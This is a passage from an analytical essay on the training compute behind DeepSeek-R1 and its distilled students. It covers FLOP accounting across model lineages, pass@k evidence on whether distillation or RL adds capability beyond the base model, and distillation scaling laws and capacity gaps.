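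After the correction, 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 101,000 GPU hours means that the chips worked at less than 2% of their peak, when Epoch AI had considered even 5% unrealistically low. Much of the shortfall may be time spent waiting for long outputs to finish. DeepSeek generated outputs in rounds of 8,192, enough for 16 training steps, so the 10,400 steps took 650 rounds. The run lasted 198 hours, or about 18 minutes per round. A model writes one token at a time, and a round isn't complete until its longest output is. At 50 tokens per second, roughly the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, an output at the 32,768-token limit takes 11 minutes and one at the 65,536-token limit takes 22. If at least one output in every round reached the limit, generating the longest outputs would take about 140 of the 198 hours. The actual share may have been smaller, because DeepSeek sped up generation with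 a method that drafts several tokens at once.

The table's "up to 15%" for the 32B student is therefore probably far too high. If the rest of R1's training achieved the same FLOP per chip-hour as R1-Zero's, all 147,000 hours come to about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the ratio at that stage is around 0.3%. The last row would hardly change, but the low ends of its ranges would be the better estimates.

R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during its RL run, with no stronger model writing its solutions. A large gain at a tiny compute ratio is therefore possible without a teacher, at least for a base model as large as DeepSeek-V3-Base.

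### The RL run on Qwen2.5-32B

DeepSeek's attempt to improve Qwen2.5-32B by RL alone had the same batch size as the R1-Zero run and about as many steps, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per output. For an ordinary model like this one, generating a token and training on it take 8 FLOP per parameter in all. The average length is again uncertain. If it was 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI inferred for R1-Zero, the run took:

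10,000 × 512 × 4,000 × (3.25 × 10¹⁰) × 8 ≈ 5.3 × 10²¹ FLOP,

or 0.15% of the model's pretraining. If every output had reached the limit, the total would be 4.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.2%, before adding attention. (DeepSeek also ran a reference copy of the model over each output, to stop training from drifting too far. This would add about a quarter.)

The RL run took between 2 and 26 times as much compute as fine-tuning the 32B student, and the student still did better on every benchmark. Sampling may have taken up to 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, so including it could remove most or all of the difference in compute. If the whole lineage is included, distillation took at least 75 times as much compute as the RL run, and perhaps 700 times as much.

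The RL run used around 1% of the FLOP of pretraining or less, and was large only compared with the distillation run. DeepSeek called the computing power for this kind of RL enormous, which describes the GPU hours better than the FLOP if generating long outputs left most of the chips' capacity idle here too.

### Sharing one teacher among many students

The last row of the table includes the teacher's full compute in each student's total, although all six students were trained on the same samples. DeepSeek also used the samples to train R1 itself, which it would presumably have built even without distillation.

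If the six students split the teacher's compute equally, each would be assigned about 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP at the high end of the estimates. That is 390% of pretraining compute for the 1.5B student, 18% for the 32B student and 10% for the 70B student. DeepSeek could instead divide the compute in proportion to the students' sizes, on the grounds that larger models take more compute to train anyway. The ratio would then be about 27% for both the 1.5B and 32B students, and 32% for the 70B student. The 1.5B student's ratio can thus be 0.05%, 27%, 390% or 2,400%, depending on how much of the teacher's compute is counted, even when the measurements are not in dispute.

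Either way of sharing might suit a company that wants to divide its costs, but neither is much use for judging a ceiling. Training a seventh student on the samples would reduce the compute assigned to each of the first six without changing their weights or what they had learned.

The count can also depend on who trains the student. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute that a developer spends on the way to its final system, but not the compute behind existing open resources that the developer gets for free, partly because everyone can already use them without effort. Under this proposal, a company that used R1's public weights to train Qwen2.5-32B would count only the sampling and the fine-tuning, probably well under 1% of the base model's pretraining. DeepSeek would also count the training of R1 and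 DeepSeek-V3, so two identical students could have ratios of 0.1% and 100%. The proposal suggests that regulators may still want to count a developer's own recent open releases, which would stop it from publishing a half-finished model to get it out of the count.

### Where the lineage ends

Adding up the training compute in a model's lineage is simple if each model has one parent, but DeepSeek-V3 and R1 were each used to make the other. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3 was used to help prepare its training data. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that DeepSeek-V3 had already learned some of its reasoning from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models".

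Each training run used only models that already existed, so the order of events isn't circular, but compute could still be counted twice. If the R1-series model that taught DeepSeek-V3 was also built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, as the published R1 was, then adding the full lineage of DeepSeek-V3 to the full lineage of R1 would count the same pretraining run twice. The 32B student's ratio would jump from roughly 100% to nearly 200%. Listing every training run in the student's ancestry and counting each one once avoids this error. If the earlier R1-series model had a different base, that base's pretraining belongs on the list too.

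Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as their example of a misleadingly narrow count, since its widely quoted budget of about $6 million leaves out the training of R1. The objection is right in principle, but the omitted amount seems small in this case. DeepSeek prices the published R1's 147,000 GPU hours at $294,000, using the same $2 hourly rate as for DeepSeek-V3. That would add about 5% to DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million, if the R1 model used as V3's teacher cost about as much as the published one.

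Text written by other companies' models is harder to account for. DeepSeek says it pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But it found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that the base model may have indirectly picked up knowledge from those models. If it did, a full count of the compute behind the R1 students would have to include some share of OpenAI's compute. Nobody can calculate that share, because doing so would require knowing how much of the web text came from OpenAI's models, how much DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from it and how much compute OpenAI had used.

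This also affects the divisor of the compute ratio. For R1 itself, the divisor is the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3-Base. If some of what DeepSeek-V3-Base knows came from OpenAI's models, then 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP understates the compute behind it, just as a student's fine-tuning compute understates the compute behind the student. DeepSeek evidently avoided newer base models for this reason when it tested whether RL could produce long reasoning in a model that had never encountered reasoning traces from other models. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1.

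Some developers deliberately put model-written text into pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, with the help of the stronger GPT-4o, took about 25% as much compute as the model's pretraining budget, and calls this a relatively extreme case. Meta trained the small and medium Llama 4 models partly by distillation from a much larger one, Behemoth. If someone fine-tunes one of these models and divides the fine-tuning compute by the model's own pretraining compute, the divisor omits the teacher's compute. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute include pretraining and post-training but not the generation of synthetic data, so a ratio based on them would omit it too.

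Even the fullest count in the table includes only training runs whose results DeepSeek used. The technical report's figures exclude earlier research and test runs, and the 147,000 hours for R1 exclude preparatory experiments on older chips with a model of about 30 billion parameters. Epoch AI examined several AI companies and found that final training runs accounted for a minority of their spending on research and development compute. If that was true of DeepSeek, including its experiments would more than double the teacher's side of the count. But Alibaba and Meta must also have run experiments for Qwen and Llama, so the divisor would grow too, and the ratio could rise or fall.

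## Did the students learn something new, or use what they already had?

If the whole lineage is counted, fine-tuning the 32B student took about as much compute as pretraining its base model. How much that matters depends on what the teacher contributed. If its traces only made the base models do reliably what they could already do occasionally, the base model still sets the ceiling, and the teacher was just one way of reaching it. If the traces let the students solve problems the base models couldn't, some of the students' ability came from compute spent on a different model, and nobody could have predicted that ability from the base model's pretraining.

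### Accuracy and capability

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, separate two things that training can improve, which they call accuracy and capability. If pᵢ is the probability that a model solves problem i in a single attempt, then over N problems:

- accuracy = (1/N) × Σ pᵢ
- capability at k attempts = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The first is pass@1 and the second is pass@k. A model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. In their example, one model solves two problems 90% of the time and a third 0.3% of the time, while another solves each of the three half the time. The first model has the higher accuracy, 60% against 50%. But with 256 attempts per problem, it averages only 84.5%, while the second is almost certain to solve all three.

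If distillation only draws out existing ability, the student's lead over the base model in pass@k should vanish as k grows. If it adds ability, the student should stay ahead even at large k and solve some problems that the base model never does.

"Never" needs a practical definition, since a language model gives every possible text some tiny probability. Kim and colleagues treat a problem as out of reach if 256 attempts all fail, and infer with 95% confidence that pᵢ is then below about 1.2%. But even a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. So a student that leads at k = 256 can solve problems that the base model doesn't solve in practice, but the base model may have had a very small chance of solving them.

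### RL-trained models lose their lead

Yue and colleagues made this comparison mainly for models trained with RL. They compared three Qwen2.5 base models (7B, 14B and 32B) and Llama-3.1-8B with the RL-trained versions that Zeng and colleagues had released, using six benchmarks that ranged from grade-school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) to AIME 2024. Each model got up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with more attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

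They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it at intervals on 821 other problems from the collection and on MATH-500:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
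| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, accuracy nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by five points. Five other RL algorithms produced pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7% on the same problems, so the result doesn't depend on one algorithm. On MATH-500, the base model already solves 96% of the problems within 256 attempts, which leaves little room for improvement.

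The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained by Zeng and colleagues solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

To limit the effect of lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the base model could occasionally guess without reasoning. They then read the successful solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model had sound solutions to four of its six.

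The distilled model behaved differently from the RL-trained ones. They compared DeepSeek's 7B student with its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the student's curve stayed well above the base model's over the whole range of k. They conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher and RL does not. This result comes from a single student and is shown only in a graph, without exact figures. They also tested a model that other researchers had trained with RL from DeepSeek's 14B student. It lost its lead over that student at large k, just as the other RL-trained models had lost theirs over their base models. If the first result is right, distillation can raise a model's limit, and RL applied afterwards stays within the new limit.

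### Why imitation could reach further than RL

The usual RL algorithm in these experiments, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and scores each attempt relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when every attempt fails, all rewards are zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem 0.2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will include a success only about 3% of the time. Updates from easier problems keep changing the weights and can make the rare success even rarer. Kim and colleagues observed this on MATH-500. Their 1.5B base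 model had solved 18 of the problems between one and four times in 256 attempts, and after RL it no longer solved three of them.

A student that learns from a teacher's trace doesn't have to find the solution first. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises −log p, where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, compare this with a rival loss, −p:

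gradient of −log p = (1/p) × gradient of −p

The factor 1/p gives extra weight to tokens to which the student assigned low probability. Distillation therefore pushes the student strongly toward a step it would almost never have taken, whereas RL cannot reinforce that step until the student happens to take it. So it is plausible that distillation can add what RL on the same base model cannot.

### A student trained only on problems it could already solve

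Kim and colleagues wanted to know which part of the teacher's traces made the difference. A trace shows a way of reasoning, such as checking steps and going back after a mistake, but it can also contain mathematics that the student didn't know. To separate the two, they compared three models:

- Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base model.
- DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which started from that base model.
- A student of their own, which also started from that base model and was meant to learn the way of reasoning without any new knowledge.

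To train their own student, they started with the 7,500 training questions in MATH, the dataset that MATH-500 comes from. They dropped every question that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, then answered each remaining question eight times, and they fine-tuned the base model on up to four correct answers per question.

Their student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%. At larger k, the base model matched and even overtook it, as with RL. DeepSeek's student stayed ahead throughout. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 70.0%, against 56.7% for the base model, and another 256 attempts did not raise the base model's score.

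They also followed the problems in MATH-500 that the base model had found hardest without failing completely:

| What happened after distillation | DeepSeek's student | Their own student |
|---|---|---|
| 18 problems that the base model solved 1–4 times in 256: fell to zero | 2 | 7 |
| 34 problems that it solved 5–16 times in 256: became clearly harder | 0 | 10 |

Their own student had improved on the easier problems but got worse on the hardest ones. They conclude that distillation raises capability only when it brings new knowledge, and that learning to reason differently raises only accuracy. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B in place of the 1.5B model, and again the base model caught up with its student.

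The finding that DeepSeek's student beats its base model at large k is fairly convincing. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, of which the student solved 21 (70.0%) and the base model 17 (56.7%), and a gap of four would be weak evidence by itself. But the MATH-500 results also support the finding, as does Yue and colleagues' curve for the 7B student.

The explanation has much weaker support, because the two students differ in more than new knowledge. They had different teachers, and DeepSeek's student trained on about 800,000 samples, including code and science. The other student trained only on the MATH training questions that the base model had solved at least once. These made up 97.2% of the set, or about 7,290 questions, with at most 29,000 traces. DeepSeek's student scores 83.9% on MATH-500. The other student learned less in every respect, and may have missed the harder problems simply because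 its training was too short or its problems too easy.

The 97.2% figure also means that the filter removed only about 210 of the 7,500 questions, and it is hard to believe that the missing knowledge was in those. The comparison does not include a student trained by the same teacher on all 7,500, which would have tested this. The filter could also have let new knowledge through. A base model that solves a question once in 256 attempts may have used a clumsy method, and the teacher's answer may use a theorem or trick that the base model didn't know.

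### Holding the amount of data fixed

Two later studies avoid the problem of unequal data, though neither measures pass@k at large k.

Yu and colleagues used a much stricter test of whether the base model could already solve a problem. They kept only problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts, which left 444 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. They then collected enough traces on these problems to match the size of a dataset built from 3,000 random problems. Students trained on the easy problems improved about as much on mathematics benchmarks as students trained on the random set.

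Whether the traces' final answers were correct hardly mattered either. Students trained only on traces with wrong final answers gained 94.7% as much in mathematics as students trained on correct traces. They even improved on the questions whose wrong answers they had studied. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 21.5 points on those questions after training on the wrong traces, and 23.3 points after training on correct traces for the same questions. This makes it very unlikely that the students were memorising solutions.

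Their teacher was Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. It has less than a third as many parameters as the largest student, a 14B model, so it probably didn't teach that student much mathematics. But its traces averaged only about 1,300 tokens, a quarter of the length of DeepSeek's samples, so students may learn something else from longer traces.

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, found much the same for on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores what the student writes. Students trained on 25,000 mathematics problems ended with nearly identical accuracy whether the problems were ones the teacher had solved in all of four attempts, ones it had solved in none, or a random selection. They also tried selecting problems by the student's own success. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which had already been distilled once, averaged 41.4% across six benchmarks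 whether it trained only on problems it always solved, only on problems it never solved in four attempts, or on the full range.

These results support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy can rise without new problem-specific knowledge. Their other conclusion, that new knowledge is what raises capability, remains untested. A direct test would train two students on the same number of traces from the same teacher, one student on problems the base model can solve and the other on problems it can't, and compare them at several hundred attempts per problem.

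### New facts or new ways of working?

Very small datasets make the knowledge explanation harder to believe. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 920 of R1's traces, one for each AIME problem from 1983 to 2023. The model's pass@8 on AIME 2025 rose from 27.9% to 74.7%, while the best of three RL-trained versions of the same base model reached 53.4%.

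They then examined what the student had picked up. It often used words like "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which are also common in R1's answers but almost never appear in the base model's. When they blocked these words, the student's AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, still far above the base model's 16.8%. Its MATH-500 score fell by only two points. With "wait" and "alternatively" blocked, the student sometimes switched to Chinese to express the same doubts. So it had learned to reconsider its approach, and the words were only part of that. GPT-4o counted about eight changes of approach per AIME 2025 answer without the block and about five with it.

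Hesitation isn't essential to good reasoning, however. The small RL-trained models that Kim and colleagues examined became more accurate while using fewer hesitation words, and their answers stayed about the same length. R1's style may not be the best one to copy, either. In a controlled comparison, *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that students of gpt-oss-120b generalised better than students of DeepSeek-R1, even though the R1 students fitted their training data more closely. Letting the students write up to 96,000 tokens did not close the gap.

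*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) compared distillation at two stages of training, using the same mixture of data at both. Moderate distillation during pretraining tended to improve both reasoning and factual recall, but in a student that had already acquired a good deal of knowledge, distillation favoured reasoning over recall. DeepSeek's students also had a good deal of knowledge when they began to learn from their teacher's traces. The comparison is indirect, though, because the students in this study learned from the teacher's probabilities.

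Distillation could add to what a model can do even if the students mostly learned a way of working. A model might be one that can state every theorem a problem requires but still fails in a thousand attempts, because it never detects its mistakes and starts again. Teaching it to do that would add no facts, but it would raise pass@k at any practical k. Kim and colleagues instead link reasoning patterns to accuracy and knowledge to capability, which implies that distilling a way of working only draws out what the model already had.

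Cai and colleagues provide some evidence that this can happen. They sampled each model 256 times per problem to find the limit of what it could solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher's traces for 20 problems near that limit, and then trained it with RL. They ran this cycle three times. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas with ordinary RL it fell by 0.5 points. After training, the models solved 226 of the 538 problems they had originally failed in all 256 attempts, but they no longer solved 38 others that they had solved before.

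About 60 traces per model cannot contain the specific knowledge needed for all those problems. However, the method differs from ordinary RL both in using these traces and in selecting the RL problems by difficulty. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a later distilled model, got only 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt, while even the smallest of DeepSeek's first six students scores 83.9%. The test settings must have been a poor fit for some of these models, and part of the gain may come from learning to cope with them.

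In medicine, the evidence favours the view that students use what they already had. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each of 1,273 medical exam questions before and after distillation. The most common answer changed from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. In most of the 159 cases, the right answer had already been the base model's second most common answer. But the questions are multiple-choice, so a model will often give the right answer at least once in 64 samples without sound reasoning, which makes the base model look more capable than it is.

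### Is RL really limited by the base model?

The contrast between distillation and RL depends on the claim that RL cannot go beyond its base model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate over this claim unresolved. It cites a formal result that RL of this kind makes no progress if the base model cannot produce any correct answers. Real models usually produce a few, so the result doesn't settle how much RL can improve them.

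Some newer work supports Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right only after RL when judged by its single most likely answer. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short RL runs mainly taught it to format its answers properly, though longer runs also modestly improved its reasoning.

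Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much an RL-trained model's choices differ from its base model's. They had Qwen3-4B-Base answer 120 AIME problems, but substituted the RL-trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of it. The base model evidently already had most of what it needed. Still, 4% is about 250 tokens in an answer of average length, and the RL-trained model had to read everything written so far to choose them.

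The clearest evidence on the other side comes from agents, models that use tools over several steps. *KARL* (2026) trained a search agent with RL, and the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in sixteen. The improvement is big, but sixteen attempts are too few to show what the base model could do with hundreds. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) allowed 64 attempts. On one category of questions, the RL-trained agent solved 81%, the base model 77% and a model fine-tuned on expert demonstrations 73%. So RL slightly extended what the agent could do, while imitation, which is how the distilled students learned, reduced it. The RL-trained agent did not improve in mathematics, which was not part of its training.

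RL can also improve the solutions a model writes. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct answers to the MATH training questions, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they instead used correct answers from the RL-trained version of the same model, accuracy rose to 74.2%, close to the RL-trained model's 74.8%. The teacher was the same size as the student and shared its pretraining, so a useful teacher does not always require another large pretraining run.

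### What pass@k leaves out

Pass@k at large k depends on how varied a model's attempts are as well as on its knowledge and skills. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) fine-tuned a model for variety without a stronger teacher, and the share of programming problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts rose by 8 to 12 points. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with their mixture of two models. The mixture solved 67.5% of the AIME problems in 256 attempts, while the RL-trained model alone, though slightly more accurate, solved 61.4%. RL-trained models' losses at large k are therefore partly due to less varied attempts, and further training might restore that variety. Similarly, a distilled student's lead at large k may come partly from more varied attempts and not only from new knowledge or skills.

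Comparing models at the same k also favours those that write longer answers. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the student used about 15,000 tokens per AIME 2025 answer and the base model about 1,100, so eight attempts by the student used about as many tokens as 110 by the base model. Giving both models the same number of tokens would shrink the student's lead, and nobody has yet made that comparison for DeepSeek's students at large k. An equal token budget probably would not remove the 1.5B student's lead, since the base model's score on AIME 2025 did not change between 256 and 512 attempts.

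Even where the base model catches up, its one correct answer still has to be found among hundreds of wrong ones. A computer can do this for a program that comes with tests, but usually not for a medical diagnosis or a laboratory procedure. In those cases, a student that is right most of the time can do something that its base model, for practical purposes, could not.

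## What limits how much a student can take from a teacher?

None of DeepSeek's six students caught up with R1, though the larger ones generally came closer. So a weaker version of the ceiling claim could still be true. Even if pretraining doesn't fix how good a model can get, the base model may limit how much of a teacher's ability it can absorb. That limit could come from the model's size, since a network with few parameters can represent only so much, however it is trained. It could also come from what the model learned in pretraining, because a short fine-tuning run has to build on that. Pretraining the same network for longer changes what it has learned but not its size.

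### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on size in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned from scratch to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, so this was pretraining by distillation, not fine-tuning. The researchers used 697 runs to fit a formula that predicts the student's loss on ordinary text.

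The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the actual next token. A loss of 2.00 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 2.50 to about 8%.

The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a gap that depends on the student's size, the amount of text it trains on and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as good as a large one trained briefly if they predict text equally well.

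The formula needs one other quantity, the loss that the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. With N for the student's parameters, D for its training tokens and the fitted numbers filled in, this is:

L₀ = 1.220 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452

If the teacher's loss is L_T, the distilled student's loss is:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−2.549) × [1 + (L_T/(1.315 × L₀))^11.1]^(−47.0) × (2243/N^0.321 + 24181/D^0.637)^0.764

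Everything after the first L_T is the gap, a product of three factors. The first grows as the teacher gets better. The second compares the teacher with what the student could have learned alone: it is close to 0 if the teacher is much the weaker of the two and close to 1 if the teacher is much the stronger. The third shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more text. (The gap is always positive, so the formula never lets a student beat its teacher. In the experiments, some students that were larger than their teachers did.)

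The table applies the formula to a student with 198 million parameters, one of the sizes in the study. Each teacher trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Student's loss after 4 billion tokens | After 128 billion | After 512 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 2.79 | 2.48 | 2.44 |
| 546 million parameters | 2.51 | 2.67 | 2.54 | 2.53 |
| 1.82 billion | 2.25 | 2.60 | 2.45 | 2.42 |
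| 7.75 billion | 2.00 | 2.54 | 2.47 | 2.45 |

With 4 billion tokens, every teacher helps and the strongest helps most. With 128 billion, the middle teacher is best. Its loss is 2.25, and the student's is higher by 0.126 × 0.475 × 3.35 = 0.20, which gives the student a loss of 2.45. With the largest teacher, the gap is 0.170 × 0.814 × 3.35 = 0.46, and the student's loss is 2.47. The largest teacher's loss is 0.25 lower than the middle teacher's, but the gap between teacher and student is 0.26 wider. With 512 billion tokens, the student would do slightly better with no teacher than with the largest one.

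In the last columns, the differences between the two stronger teachers are smaller than the formula's error of about 1%, so the exact crossing points are not reliable. But Busbridge and colleagues also saw both patterns in their training runs.

Under the formula for ordinary training, this student's loss approaches about 2.38 as the amount of text grows without limit. For a student with a billion parameters, the limit is about 2.08. Busbridge and colleagues checked numerically that distillation from the best possible teacher leads to almost the same limits. Distillation can bring a model to the best loss for its size sooner, but it can't improve on that loss. The model's parameter count sets this ceiling, regardless of how long the original training run was.

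### Why a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student

Researchers call the harm done by an overly strong teacher the "capacity gap". Busbridge and colleagues prove that it occurs in a simplified mathematical setting, where a model is a sum of simple functions whose combined strength has a fixed limit.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose the truth consists of four parts, each with strength 1, and a model's squared strengths may add up to at most 1. A weak teacher that can represent only the first part learns it at full strength. A strong teacher that can represent all four learns each at strength ½. The strong teacher is closer to the truth, with an error of 1 against 1.73. But a student that can represent only the first part learns it at full strength from the weak teacher and at half strength from the strong one, because three quarters of the strong teacher's total squared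 strength is in parts the student cannot represent.

The pattern is less regular in real language models, but the mismatch between the student's and the teacher's probabilities did grow with the teacher's ability in every case Busbridge and colleagues examined. The teacher's size alone does not explain this. In an experiment with very small networks, they trained a teacher of fixed size on increasing amounts of data, and past a certain point its student got worse. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) reaches a related result for linear classifiers, where a low-capacity student learns only the part of the teacher's knowledge that it can represent.

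### When distillation saves compute

According to Busbridge and colleagues, distillation beats ordinary training only if the student's compute or data stays below a limit, which is higher for larger students, and the teacher already exists or has uses besides training this one student. Above that limit, ordinary training matches distillation from a perfectly chosen teacher and beats distillation from any other.

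The 198-million-parameter student shows why the second condition matters. By the usual counting rules, distilling it on 128 billion tokens from the 1.82-billion-parameter teacher takes:

- training the student: 6 × (1.98 × 10⁸) × (1.28 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- running the teacher on the same text: 2 × (1.82 × 10⁹) × (1.28 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- training the teacher: 6 × (1.82 × 10⁹) × (3.64 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP

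Training the teacher and then distilling from it takes about 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP in total and reaches a loss of 2.45. Ordinary training on 512 billion tokens takes 6.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP and reaches 2.44, so it is the better choice for anyone who would have to train the teacher first. For someone who had already saved the teacher's probabilities, distillation would take a quarter of the compute of the ordinary run.

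The paper also estimates that a student with 500 million parameters reaches a loss of 2.4 with about three quarters of the compute of ordinary training, and that one with 10 billion reaches 2.2 with about half. According to an appendix, these figures include the compute used to train the teacher, but that contradicts the paper's main result, so they presumably exclude it.

In this setting, then, a developer can't get more from a fixed total of compute by passing some of it through a teacher.

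### What carries over to reasoning models

Unlike the students in the scaling study, DeepSeek's students had already been pretrained, and they learned from written traces without access to the teacher's probabilities. Their gains were in competition mathematics, whereas the scaling study's models scored near chance on a standard set of school maths problems. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for students trained on a teacher's text, such as DeepSeek's, but say they cannot be sure.

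The fitted numbers certainly do not carry over. The size limit should, in some form, because it follows from what a network can represent and not from how anyone trains it. But DeepSeek's students seem to have been nowhere near it. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team compares them with its own small models, which it also made by distillation:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
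|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's student from Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek's student from Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 73.8 | 65.6 |

A model with an eighth as many parameters as DeepSeek's 32B student did as well on one test and much better on the other. So a lack of parameters didn't hold the larger students back.

Pretraining compute does not explain the difference either. Qwen3-4B trained on 36 trillion tokens, using about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the 3.5 × 10²⁴ estimated earlier for Qwen2.5-32B. Better pretraining data, better teachers or a better distillation method might explain it, but the Qwen team changed all three at once. Qwen3-4B's pretraining text also included trillions of tokens produced with the help of older Qwen models, so some distillation took place before fine-tuning began.

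### Small students and long traces

In fine-tuning, the clearest demonstration of a capacity gap is by Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They fine-tuned ten models of different sizes, all already instruction-tuned, on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. In one comparison, the solutions were either long traces from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, or short ones from an ordinary model of the same size. In the other, they came from either a 72B or a 3B teacher. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

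| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short traces, and larger ones learned more from long traces. Four Llama models showed the same pattern. The choice of teacher mattered less for the small students. Some of the differences are too small to interpret, because each model gave one answer per problem and a single AIME problem moves the five-benchmark average by two thirds of a point.

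These results seem to conflict with DeepSeek's. Its smallest student, with only 1.5 billion parameters, was trained largely on long traces and improved a great deal. But it had about a hundred times as many samples, and it started from a model specialised in mathematics. The specialisation may matter, because when Li and colleagues tested a maths-specialised 1.5B model, long traces put it at much less of a disadvantage than they did the general model of the same size. They suspect that small models do poorly mainly because they have too little knowledge of the subject.

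If that is right, what a model learned before fine-tuning limits what it can take from a teacher, even at a fixed model size. This is the best support in this group of experiments for the weaker ceiling claim. It still doesn't support measuring the ceiling in FLOP, because the two models' training differed in content, not just in amount.

The small students could also have scored higher with a different mix of data. When Li and colleagues mixed one part long traces with four parts short ones, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9, better than with either kind alone. Mixing may not always help, though. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Luo and colleagues in which small students got much worse after training on even a small amount of long-trace data.

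### The case against imitation in 2023

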